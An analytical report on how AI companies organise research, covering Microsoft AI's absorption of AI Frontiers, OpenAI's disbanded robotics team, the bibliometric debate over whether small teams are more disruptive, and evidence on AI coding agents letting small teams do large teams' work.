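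Langford thought the September 2026 move into Microsoft AI made sense in principle, because each side was ahead of the other in some areas and combining them would concentrate their efforts. But he objected to the people in charge, who had come from the start-up Inflection. "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research," he wrote. By his account, a team that only scales spends most of its time finding, making and refining data, which was very different from the work he and his colleagues did.

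Langford's example of what Microsoft might be missing is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design he co-authored. It uses recursion, meaning the network feeds some of its results back into itself. Langford says experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, suggest that a variant might match a model twice its size. He invites readers to estimate the value of halving the cost of training and running models. If a company spends $20 billion a year on these, halving that would save $10 billion a year. A research group costing $500 million a year, including chips, would then pay for itself if it had a 5% chance each year of finding such an improvement, even if the saving lasted only a year.

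The published evidence shows a more modest gain than a halving. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in the original paper, models with one billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, did as well or nearly as well as standard ones trained on about 50% more tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 times as many parameters and was pre-trained on about 38 times as many tokens. Many improvements shrink or vanish at much larger scales. The only way to find out whether this one lasts is to try the design in much larger runs, and the people who control those runs have little reason to take the risk for someone else's idea.

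ByteDance's experiments also complicate Langford's case, because they show how easily research spreads between companies. If Microsoft's researchers publish a good idea, any competitor can use it, and Microsoft can use the ideas others publish. An executive might reasonably decide to leave exploratory research to others and spend the money on chips. But the company would still need people who can recognise a good idea early and make it work at scale. Those people tend to be researchers, and they may not stay where nobody wants their own ideas. Langford left for roughly that reason, and he thought every other member of the unit's founding leadership had reached a similar conclusion.

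Microsoft does not appear to have answered Langford directly. On 14 September, nearly eight weeks before his post, Microsoft Research had updated the lab's web page to state that AI Frontiers had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there, with Ece Kamar as its director. EconoTimes points out that when Langford called AI Frontiers "over", he could have meant the original group or the whole lab. Both accounts could be right if the work on agents continued while the work on new network designs stopped.

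Langford's description of Microsoft AI as hostile to research is probably too strong. Suleyman, who runs it, attributed most of his transcription model's gains to its design as well as its data, and finding that design took research. The dispute seems to be about what kind of research is worth doing. Microsoft AI apparently funds work that improves the next model within a known plan, whereas Langford wanted to change the plan.

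### OpenAI's robotics team

OpenAI has closed a robotics team twice, and the first closure is the strongest case for concentrating on one programme. In 2019 the first team trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, mostly in simulation, varying the friction and the weight of objects so that the hand could cope with the real world. OpenAI wound the team down in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later said that robot data was too scarce and that other methods offered a more efficient route to AGI, according to Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). The company put its effort into language models and released ChatGPT in 2022.

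OpenAI then had to start again in robotics. Shao dates the new team to 2024, and The Decoder to January 2025. By early 2026 OpenAI had about 100 people working in three shifts to collect robot data at a laboratory in San Francisco and was planning a second site, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). Around the start of June, Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced OpenAI Robotics with 19 vacancies. OpenAI disbanded the team 166 days later, according to 宋's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* ("OpenAI disbands its robotics team", 2026). Some of the vacancies were still listed on the company's website afterwards.

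OpenAI confirmed the change in November. The researchers joined the main research department under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applied staff went to a division under Greg Brockman, its president. OpenAI told Shao that it was trying to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on models such as Sora, a video generator that has to represent some of how the physical world behaves, but they had since found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly.

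Independent evidence partly supports this. In October Nvidia published results from a simulated test of robots handling objects. An agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for specialised robotics models on the same leaderboard. 宋 notes that the agent needed Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to do so well, and that the model succeeded 66.3% of the time when it generated its output directly, which is still higher than the specialised models' rate.

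A simulation leaves out much of what makes robotics difficult. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, points to the delay in sending data to a remote data centre and back. A robot that corrects its grip 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction, and the round trip alone could easily take longer. A large general model might decide what the robot should do next while a small specialised program on the machine controls its fingers. Russ Tedrake of MIT adds that companies with robots on factory floors gather site-specific data that no general dataset can replace.

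So the test is a good reason to have robotics researchers work closely with the people who train GPT models, but a weaker reason to separate them from the hardware staff. If a robot keeps dropping things, the cause may lie in the model, the controller or the hand, and the people who understand these parts are now split between two executives. OpenAI has made it easier for robotics researchers to coordinate with the GPT staff, but harder for them to coordinate with the hardware staff on faults like this.

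Money probably mattered too. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and the company later dropped Sora to free up compute. A robotics team would have been an obvious target for cuts even if GPT-6 Astra had been unable to pick up a block. If OpenAI keeps paying for the data laboratory and shows the humanoid robot that Altman has promised for 2027, the technical explanation will look more convincing than the financial one.

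Other companies drew a different conclusion from the same progress, and 宋 lists several that were increasing their spending on robotics during those 166 days. Figure, OpenAI's former partner, planned to use up to 100,000 chips to train robot models, and Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which improves control of a robot's whole body. Google takes a middle course by having specialists adapt its general model to robots.

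### What small groups still do

All three companies still leave some work to small groups. At Microsoft, teams of about ten build specialised audio and image models, which are cheap enough to train separately. Google develops new products in its Labs incubator, and Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, which can pursue drug discovery without waiting for a Gemini release. OpenAI set up OAI Labs to look for new ways for people to use its models, but has announced little from the group.

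In each case the group can build the whole system itself or add to a finished model, and can test the result without asking anyone to retrain the flagship model. Robotics at OpenAI met that condition until the flagship model seemed to be the best robot controller. Langford's work on new network designs never met it. Meta is less of an exception than it appears, because it also has one main programme, with TBD Lab as the small group at its centre.

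## Do small teams do better research?

Small research teams may be slightly more likely than large ones to send a field in a new direction, but the evidence is weak. It comes mostly from scientific papers, and researchers have argued about it since a well-known 2019 study reported the pattern. An analysis of 47 million papers reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026. None of these studies compares small and large teams inside one AI company.

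### The claim that small teams disrupt

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) compared teams of different sizes using scientific papers, US patents and GitHub software projects. The version that *Nature* published in 2019 covered more than 65 million works from 1954 to 2014, according to *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025).

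A citation count measures how much attention a paper gets, but not why. Wu and colleagues wanted to distinguish work that displaces earlier ideas from work that builds on them. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the papers it drew on, and developmental if later authors usually cite them together.

To measure this they used the disruption index, which other researchers had devised for patents:

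D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for a purely developmental paper, to 1, for a purely disruptive one.

For example, suppose 30 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. Then D is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. That would be unusually high, because most papers score very close to zero. *The golden cage of science* (Zhang, Bi and Zhou, 2026) reports that about 30% of 5.3 million journal articles scored between −0.001 and 0.001.

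Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write highly cited papers, but these were rarely among the most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their results.

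Wu and colleagues also compared each author's papers with one another, because different kinds of people may choose small and large teams. About two-thirds of the effect remained. In this comparison, each extra team member lowered D by 0.00018, so going from one author to ten would lower it by about 0.0016, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of their charts show percentile ranks instead of D itself. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) points out that this makes the effect look much bigger, because a tiny change in D can move a paper past many others with nearly the same score.

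One finding seems to support teams of about ten. Wu and colleagues looked at how often papers make surprising combinations of ideas from different journals. Larger teams usually know more fields, which helped them at first, but the gain levelled off at eight to ten members. It then shrank as teams grew further, and large teams did worse than solo authors. Wu and colleagues thought that distant ideas are easier to combine when a few people have experience of both than when the knowledge is spread over many. This may matter less for a team improving a language model, since its members mostly come from the same field.

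The study is a particularly poor guide to computing. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions included engineering and computer science, whose researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the study's collection of papers contained only journal articles. The software data can't fill this gap, because 69% of the projects had the maximum score of 1. Even so, *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (Yue, Jiang and Wang, 2026) applies the finding to software engineering, giving the example of REST, an influential design for web services that was mostly the work of Roy Fielding and his adviser. This example shows that a team of two can change a field, but not that small teams do so more often than large ones.

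The patent result also reversed depending on whose citations the researchers counted, which a reader who sees only the headline would not guess. Larger teams were less disruptive when the measure used citations that inventors chose themselves, but more disruptive when it used citations that patent examiners added. Wu and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the inventors' citations, since examiners tend to list competing technologies rather than the sources of an idea.

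### Longer lists of references

Suppose the example paper had reported the same research but listed more references. The same 40 later papers cite it, but five of the 30 that cited none of its original references also cite one of the added ones. That changes a to 25 and b to 15. Another 100 papers cite the added references but not the example paper, so c rises from 60 to 160. D falls by three-quarters, to (25 − 15)/200, or 0.05.

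This matters because larger teams tend to cite more papers, and both teams and reference lists have grown over time. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to Petersen and colleagues. Large teams could therefore score lower than small ones even if their research were just as disruptive.

In 2011, the journal *PNAS* began publishing some longer articles only online. Petersen and colleagues compared these with the journal's other articles to test whether the number of references affects disruption scores. The editors treated submissions in both formats alike, and the two groups had similar team sizes and citation counts. The longer articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, and had disruption scores closer to zero. The extra references explained the whole difference in scores.

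The researchers then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for the number of references and citations. With that adjustment, larger teams were slightly more disruptive, but the difference between teams of two and 25 authors was only 0.09 standard deviations. They concluded that an effect this small should not influence science policy in either direction.

In their 2025 defence of the original finding, Lin and colleagues objected that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years after publication. If other researchers are slow to notice the work of small teams, a short count will make those teams look less disruptive than they are. Lin and colleagues ran the same statistical model, which adjusts for references and citations, and reproduced the positive effect at five years. When they counted for longer, the effect turned negative at about ten years. They saw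 the same reversal in 676,831 papers from 2005 when they changed only the length of the count.

This was a good answer to Petersen and colleagues, whose result depended on the short count, but it didn't settle whether a statistical adjustment can fully remove the influence of reference lists. The original study had checked 13 other factors, including field, author and topic, but not the length of the reference list.

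Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis with every combination of the choices on which the two sides differed. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 with complete reference data. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 of the 320 versions of the analysis, and 38 showed the opposite.

They then dropped the versions they considered hard to defend, such as those that counted citations for only five years or did not compare papers by the same author. Small teams scored higher in 58 of the remaining 60, and large teams did not score significantly higher in any. But on average the score fell by only 0.9% of a standard deviation for each extra member, so a team of two would score about 5% of a standard deviation higher than a team of seven. An author in the most disruptive tenth scored 30% of a standard deviation higher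 than a typical author. If the index does measure originality, a company would gain far more from finding an unusually original researcher than from cutting a team of seven to two. However, about four-fifths of the papers came from biology and medicine, and only 1% from engineering.

### The 2026 reversal

Huang and Xie (2026) tried a different correction in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until those papers had about as many as solo-authored ones, then recalculated the disruption score, D. In the original data, D fell as team size increased, but after the deletions it rose with team size.

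They got this result for papers published before 1990 whether they counted citations over 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years, or without a limit. The counting period, which was the main point of the 2025 defence, therefore can't explain the reversal.

In another test, Huang and Xie scrambled the citation links between papers while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper almost the same. This removed any real information about which papers had displaced others, but D still fell as reference lists grew longer, by about 85% as much as in the real data. This is strong evidence that much of the fall comes from the formula itself.

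Random deletion may overcorrect, though. A solo author with room for ten references probably chooses the ten that matter most. Keeping ten of a large team's 40 references at random has a 75% chance of deleting the paper's most important predecessor. Later papers that cite both may then count as citing the team's paper alone, which raises its score. Because only the larger teams' papers lose references, this could produce part of the upward slope. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors are on the list, and they describe the exercise as a check on the index, not as proof of cause and effect.

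Their second method, the one-reference disruption index (1D), keeps every reference. It scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores, so adding references no longer automatically increases c. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

Huang and Xie checked 1D against six lists of celebrated papers, including work that won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. In a random pair of one celebrated paper and one ordinary paper, the celebrated one has the higher 1D 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list. For D, the older index, the range is 26% to 79%, so it does worse than chance on some lists.

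Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that 1D can hardly ever identify an influential paper as developmental. The score against one reference is negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the influential paper also cite that reference, and many references have too few citations for that. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 400. Even if all 400 papers that cite the reference also cite the influential paper, the score is (600 − 400)/1,000, or 0.2.

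Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and 1D weights them all equally. A paper that scores −0.6 against one famous predecessor and 0.9 against each of nine obscure ones has a 1D of 0.75, even though it mainly develops the famous work.

Lin and colleagues give an example from physics. In 1995 one team used rubidium atoms to produce a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms at extremely low temperatures. Soon afterwards a second team made a much larger one from sodium. The second team's paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier discovery rather than replacing it. Its D of −0.55 is consistent with that, while its 1D is +0.61. Of 511 Nobel papers, 107 had a negative D, and 106 of those had a positive 1D.

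They also avoided the problem with random deletion by comparing papers that had the same number of references to begin with, either 20, 30 or 40. Papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the lowest 5% for D, especially if they had ten or more authors. This shows that large teams write more of the strongly developmental papers, but it doesn't test the other half of the original claim, that small teams write more of the highly disruptive ones.

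| Objection | Reply so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Large teams score low on D because they cite more papers | Lin and colleagues still found them more developmental among papers with equal numbers of references | Whether small teams write more of the most disruptive papers |
| A five-year count underrates small teams | Huang and Xie found larger teams ahead even when they counted for 30 years or more | Whether random deletion is a fair correction |
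| 1D gives obscure references too much weight | Huang and Xie define a version that gives more weight to highly cited references, but report their main results for the unweighted one | Whether larger teams also lead on the weighted version |

An independent comparison gives little support to either index. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested eight versions on 10.7 million papers, including 592 linked to prizes or other honours. On average, a plain citation count ranked an honoured paper above a random one 95% of the time, against 88% for 1D and 47% for D. Adding 1D to the citation count almost never improved on the count alone. So 1D may do well on lists of celebrated papers mainly because those papers are famous.

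Zhou and colleagues also found that 1D, unlike D, wrongly rates review articles, which summarise other people's research, as more disruptive on average than original studies. But D falls with longer reference lists, as its critics had said, and 1D rises even more strongly. A team's habit of citing many papers therefore affects its score on both measures.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) go further, arguing in their title that the disruption index does not measure scientific innovation. In data from another study, they found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with a positive D, at 57.5% and 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suspect that the index reflects local citation habits. They also point out that a paper can score 0.33 from only three later papers, two that cite it but not its references and one that cites both.

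Even if D fails as a way to compare countries, it could still be of some use for comparing papers by the same author. But a difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation in D is not a good reason for a company to reorganise its research. The claim that large teams write more strongly developmental papers has held up better than the claim that small teams are more disruptive. A company that wants steady improvements to its main model might take this as an argument for large teams.

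### Shared leadership and too many stars

How a team divides the thinking may matter more than its size. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 accounts of who did what on papers in *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals to calculate the share of authors in leading roles, such as conceiving the research, interpreting the results or writing the paper. They then trained a model on these accounts to estimate the share for 16.4 million other papers.

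Among teams of the same size, those with more leaders produced work that was more novel and less developmental. This pattern also held when the same person moved between teams. In tests, the estimated share of leaders had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported share, so the estimates for individual papers are rough. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of research teams in East Asia, notes that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation depending on how they defined leadership.

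A team can share leadership among its members and still have little say over its budget or aims. Ten researchers might plan every experiment together but need an executive's permission to run any of them. So Xu and colleagues' result supports letting junior members help choose the ideas more than it supports freeing the team from managers.

Zhang and colleagues compared the prestige of a paper's first author, who usually does most of the research, with that of its last author, who often supervises it. They measured prestige by the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Papers were most disruptive when the two authors had similar prestige, and large teams could then be about as disruptive as small ones. When the gap in prestige was wide, even two-person teams lost their advantage.

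Teams led by two highly prestigious authors produced work that was cited more but was less disruptive than the work of teams led by two authors with little prestige. When both leaders were in the top 5% for prestige, their papers had a median of 48 citations and an average D of −0.003, compared with 9 citations and 0.015 when both were in the bottom 30%. Famous researchers may choose established topics, or other scientists may cite them differently, and the doubts about D apply here too. Still, the result does not support the hope that gathering famous people in one team will produce a change of direction.

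The best-known evidence against filling a team with stars comes from Wall Street. In *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* (2011), Boris Groysberg, Jeffrey Polzer and Hillary Elfenbein studied whether groups of equity analysts, who research companies for investors, performed better with more stars, meaning members with high status in the industry. They controlled for each analyst's own performance to look for an effect of status on the group as a whole.

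Adding star analysts to a group helped at first, then helped less, and eventually made the group perform worse. The pattern was especially strong when the stars covered only a few sectors of the economy, probably because analysts with similar expertise found it harder to work together. This limits the argument for talent density, under which every additional star is a gain.

Meta's TBD Lab may have been at particular risk of rivalry, since it hired many specialists in the same kind of model. Rivalry could also do more damage in an AI team than among analysts, because an analyst can do much of the job alone, while people training one model have to agree about data, design and the use of chips. But a shared model gives the team a common goal, and the Muse models show that a team full of expensive recruits can produce good work.

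### What a count of authors leaves out

The studies of papers measure team size by the number of authors, which could be very misleading for an AI company. Depending on how Meta credits authors, a paper on a Muse model could list only the 50 or so members of TBD Lab or also the 3,000 engineers who make practice tasks, even though the same people did the work in either case.

A company pays for each researcher, so output per person also matters. A ten-person team may have a better chance of writing a highly cited paper than one person, but ten people working separately could write ten papers, though more of those might fail. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of solo papers had never received a citation, compared with 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors. The main studies all leave out uncited papers, so a company can't use them to estimate how many failures to expect for each success.

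None of the studies measures autonomy directly, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the things they could not observe. The most relevant evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who looked at articles published between 2008 and 2012 with support from major government agencies and found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that cautious reviewers might reject bold proposals, or that teams might feel bound to follow a plan once an agency had paid for it. A small corporate team also depends on someone else's money, and it may lose any advantage of being small if executives judge its plans as a cautious grant committee would.

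Access to compute could cause a similar confusion. Leibel and Bornmann warn that small teams might do well because they work in places that support risky research, not because they are small. In AI, two teams of ten have the same number of authors, but a team with 10,000 chips can run very different experiments from one with 100. If a company gives its small teams the most chips, as Meta says it does, their success may be due more to the chips than to their size.

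The disruption index also can't measure discoveries that companies keep secret, such as a better way to train models, because no one can cite them. Companies may be more willing to publish ideas that competitors already know. Even for a published idea, Lin and colleagues think the index needs ten years or more to settle, whereas Meta released four Muse Spark models in five months.

Scientists who write separate papers can usually succeed or fail independently, but teams inside an AI company often change the same code, use the same chips and contribute to the same model, so one team's improvement can spoil another's. The GitHub data come closest to this situation, but Wu and colleagues counted a citation when a member of one project copied another project's code, and colleagues who share a repository don't need to copy each other's code. Langford's group at Microsoft shared one repository,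 so this method would have counted its 50 people as at most one team, however many small groups they formed.

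## Do AI agents let ten people do the work of a hundred?

AI agents have helped small teams build and rewrite software that would once have taken many more people. There is much less evidence that ten researchers with agents can replace a hundred. Studies of team size are little help here, because most of the papers they cover were written before agents could do this kind of work.

*AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming* (Lemire, 2026) makes the case for small teams in universities, drawing on a talk by Thore Husfeldt. Under the old model, a professor describes a research programme, wins perhaps five years of funding and spends most of it on graduate students to do the work. Lemire argues that a good plan now also works as a good prompt for an AI to carry out. He predicts more discoveries by single researchers and thinks access to the best AI will matter far more than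 access to students. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*, Zuckerberg also expects that individuals in companies could eventually handle projects that once required large teams.

For ten people to do the work of a hundred, agents have to save 90% of everyone's time, including the time people spend deciding what to do, checking results and talking to colleagues. Suppose writing code and setting up experiments is 60% of the work in a department of 100. If agents did all of that without supervision, the department would still need 40 people for the rest. To get down to ten, the company would also have to cut the remaining work by three-quarters.

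### Eleven developers at Microsoft

At a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, held up the 11 developers behind Copilot Cowork as a model for other teams. Cowork is an agent that carries out multi-step office tasks in Microsoft 365 apps. "They build a software factory that builds the product," he said, as quoted in *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template* (Arshad, 2026). He expects much of the company, which has about 223,000 employees, to work this way.

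The Copilot Cowork team started in January 2026 without any code and released Cowork worldwide about four and a half months later, according to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026), an account by one of its engineers. The team then moved the software that runs Cowork from the programming language Python to Rust while customers were using it. Agents wrote most of the code. On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can check before they enter the main version.

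That is about 135 changes per engineer, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so the engineers relied on automated checks and agent reviewers to examine every change. The engineers wrote the specifications, set limits on architecture and security, and concentrated on the riskier changes and on cases where the reviewers disagreed. Brekelmans says the process kept breaking down because the agents improved every few weeks and the team had to change how it worked.

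The number of pull requests is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can split one improvement into many small changes. The figure also covers a single day, probably an unusually busy one. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes three engineers who directed agents and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests over five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Even at that slower rate, they produced about a million lines of code.

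It is impossible to tell how many people Microsoft would have needed for Cowork without agents. The 11 developers also built on Microsoft 365's existing security systems, the company's cloud and models that other people had trained. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of Microsoft's whole Copilot business oversaw 11,000 people in June 2026. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with Cowork, but a start-up of 11 people would have had to buy or build much of what Microsoft already had.

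Nadella also had business reasons to praise the team. Microsoft sells AI agents, and three weeks earlier it had offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, though it expected fewer than 3,000 to accept. Cowork is a real achievement, but it is an exception at Microsoft. Nadella told an interviewer that he couldn't claim every part of the company had "got the memo" on AI.

### Rewriting Copilot's agent software

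A project at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gives a better measure of how much time agents can save. In 2026, GitHub used Copilot to replace the TypeScript program that runs its Copilot agents with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove the project, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

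GitHub promoted its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs use the new software. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version ran at least three times as fast as the old one.

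Toub estimated that the project would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents. With agents, it took roughly three weeks of his time and about $120,000 in AI model fees, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). If the team had been eight people working for 18 months, the project would have taken 12 person-years. Even if Toub's colleagues together spent ten times as long on it as he did, the total with agents would be about 33 person-weeks, well under one person-year. On those assumptions, agents reduced the human work more than tenfold.

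On this project, one person with agents may have done the work of ten. But the comparison depends on Toub's estimate for a job that GitHub probably would not have attempted without agents. He wrote that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". GitHub did not use the saving to shrink the team. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes a passage in which Toub says the others kept adding features while he worked on the rewrite.

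Other companies have reported similar projects. The table includes Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Shopify's shopping app, both of which Engineer's Codex describes.

| Project | Engineers | Time | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork | 11 | about 4.5 months | no code |
| OpenAI's million-line repository | 3 | 5 months | no human-written code |
| Copilot's agent software | 1, with a team behind him | 14.5 weeks | a working TypeScript program |
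| Bun | 1, with dozens of agents | 11 days | a working program in the language Zig |
| Shopify's Shop app | a core team of 6 | 12 weeks | a working app |

Rewrites suit agents because the old program is a detailed specification. An agent can give the old and new versions the same input and compare what they do. Willison (2026) notes that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, not the language the agents were replacing, so the same tests could check the new code. The main risk is behaviour that users rely on but no test covers. According to Jovanović, nobody read all 800,000 lines of the new Copilot software. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

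New products are harder than rewrites because nobody knows at the start exactly what they should do. Cowork and OpenAI's repository show that small teams can build them too, but the engineers had to supply the specification, which in a rewrite already exists in the form of the old software.

### More output for other people to review

When agents write code faster, people have more of it to check. Doubrovkine (2026), an engineering manager, found that he could open more than 20 pull requests a week alongside his full-time job. He estimated that five full-time engineers with agents would produce hundreds, and wrote that "human attention quickly became the bottleneck". If the five produced 200 pull requests a week and each took a colleague half an hour to review, they would spend 100 hours a week on reviews, half their combined working time.

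Microsoft tried a coding agent for ten months on .NET, its platform for building software. The agent opened 878 pull requests in the main repository, and the team merged 535 of them. According to daily.dev's summary of the results, the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, but some of these may have treated incorrect behaviour as correct. When an agent writes both a program and its test, the same mistake about what the program should do can appear in both, so the faulty program passes.

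Reviewing limits how small a team can get. Suppose people in a department of 100 spend a tenth of their time checking one another's work, or ten full-time jobs in total. If ten people with agents produced the same amount and checked it just as carefully, checking would take all their time. They must either let agents do most of the checking, as the Cowork team did, or check less. Agent reviewers are fast, but they may miss the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

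Agents can also make coordination between teams harder, because the same people have more proposals to discuss with each other. When several teams contribute to one model, the people who run the flagship programme have to decide which changes to include. If agents raise the number of candidate changes from ten to 100, the number of pairs that might interfere with each other rises from 45 to 4,950. Someone has to choose which pairs to test, and whoever reviews the model's safety also has more evidence to check.

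A company can reduce this burden by giving each team a separate product, since most of a team's changes then affect only its own code. Agents therefore help small teams most where small teams already worked best. They help less with a flagship model, where the output of one team's agents creates work for other teams.

### Research without a test suite

Google's experience suggests that writing code was not holding back its AI research. In October 2026, AI was writing most of the company's production code, yet Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

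The 88% figure does not measure how much time people saved, because a person may spend five minutes steering a change that would have taken a day to write. For ten people to replace a hundred, the average human time per change has to fall to a tenth of what it was. If 12% of changes need no human time, the rest can take only about 11% of the time they took before (0.1/0.88). Google has not published that number. Its report of no overall speed-up is more informative, although Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, was more positive about AI's contribution a month later.

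Scientists in other fields report gains far smaller than tenfold. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let about 83 people do the work of 100. The survey covers everyone from enthusiasts to people who rarely use AI, so the most skilled users may save far more. The scientists spent most of the saved time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to check AI output.

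In AI research, testing a hypothesis usually takes chips as well as time. Suppose an experiment takes three days to prepare and seven days to run. If agents cut the preparation to an hour, the researcher gets the result in about seven days instead of ten. Better code might shorten the run, but if a team already uses all its chips, preparing experiments faster doesn't let it run more of them.

This shortage is also an argument for small teams. In the past, a company might have needed dozens of people to write the code for its experiments and watch the runs. If agents can do that, ten researchers may be enough to keep all the chips in use. But the company loses the other people's judgement about which experiments to run, which matters more when each run is expensive.

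Agents also make it easier to be fooled by chance. Suppose a team uses them to try 200 changes to a training method, and ten of the changes help. If each useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, the team can expect about nine or ten false successes among the other 190. Even if it detects all ten real improvements, about half of its apparent successes will be mistakes. The team can repeat the promising tests, but this takes more chip time and doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

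The .NET results show a milder version of the same problem. According to daily.dev, the agent's success rate was 84.7% on cleaning up and removing code but 54.5% on making programs faster, and it struggled with architectural judgement. Better instructions raised its overall success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so people had a large influence on how well it did. Newer agents would probably score higher, but the gap between tasks fits the idea that agents do best when the right answer is easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how agents speed up the company's own research, also describes their performance as uneven.

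Lemire's argument works best for research whose results are easy to check. He notes that AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems, but a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. Good tests make a rewritten program easy to check too, while it is harder to tell whether a new way to train a model is better. AI could learn to judge open-ended research well, but its success in mathematics doesn't show that it already can.

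Discovery Loop may provide a more direct test. Jeff Dean founded the start-up in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who also came from Google. They want to let a handful of people do research that now takes large teams. At the time of *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026), they had no staff or office and had come up with the idea only weeks before. Dean and Vinyals had led the technical work on Gemini, so they know what a large team can do. The founders could presumably raise the money to hire one. If the company does important research while staying small, that will be good evidence for the claim, although four such experienced founders might do well without many agents.

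### Meta's abandoned plan

Meta came close to reorganising much of the company around the idea that agents could replace large teams. Reuters reported on the plan in August 2026, and Gergely quotes the report at length in *The Pulse*. Zuckerberg and his senior colleagues drew up the plan, called Project OT (Organization Transformation), at a retreat in January. Under it, AI would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, smaller "talent-dense" groups would oversee the AI, and many teams would shrink by 60%.

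Even under this plan, a 60% cut would leave four people doing the work of ten, a gain of 2.5 times, compared with the tenfold gain needed for ten people to do the work of a hundred. An internal presentation showed a somewhat larger gain, with teams of three to five people replacing teams of 10 to 20.

Reality Labs' pilot of "AI-native pods" was an early step in the same direction. Pod members received new titles such as "AI Builder" and "AI Pod Lead", and the internal memo promised a major jump in productivity and quality. Meta said team sizes would stay the same. That may have been true of the pilot, but the presentation shows that executives had much smaller teams in mind for the rest of the company.

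Meta planned one round of layoffs for May and another for November. The night before the first round, which cut about 10% of its staff, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes his decision to AI that "wasn't good enough". Reuters also described employees in "open revolt", and both problems may have influenced the decision.

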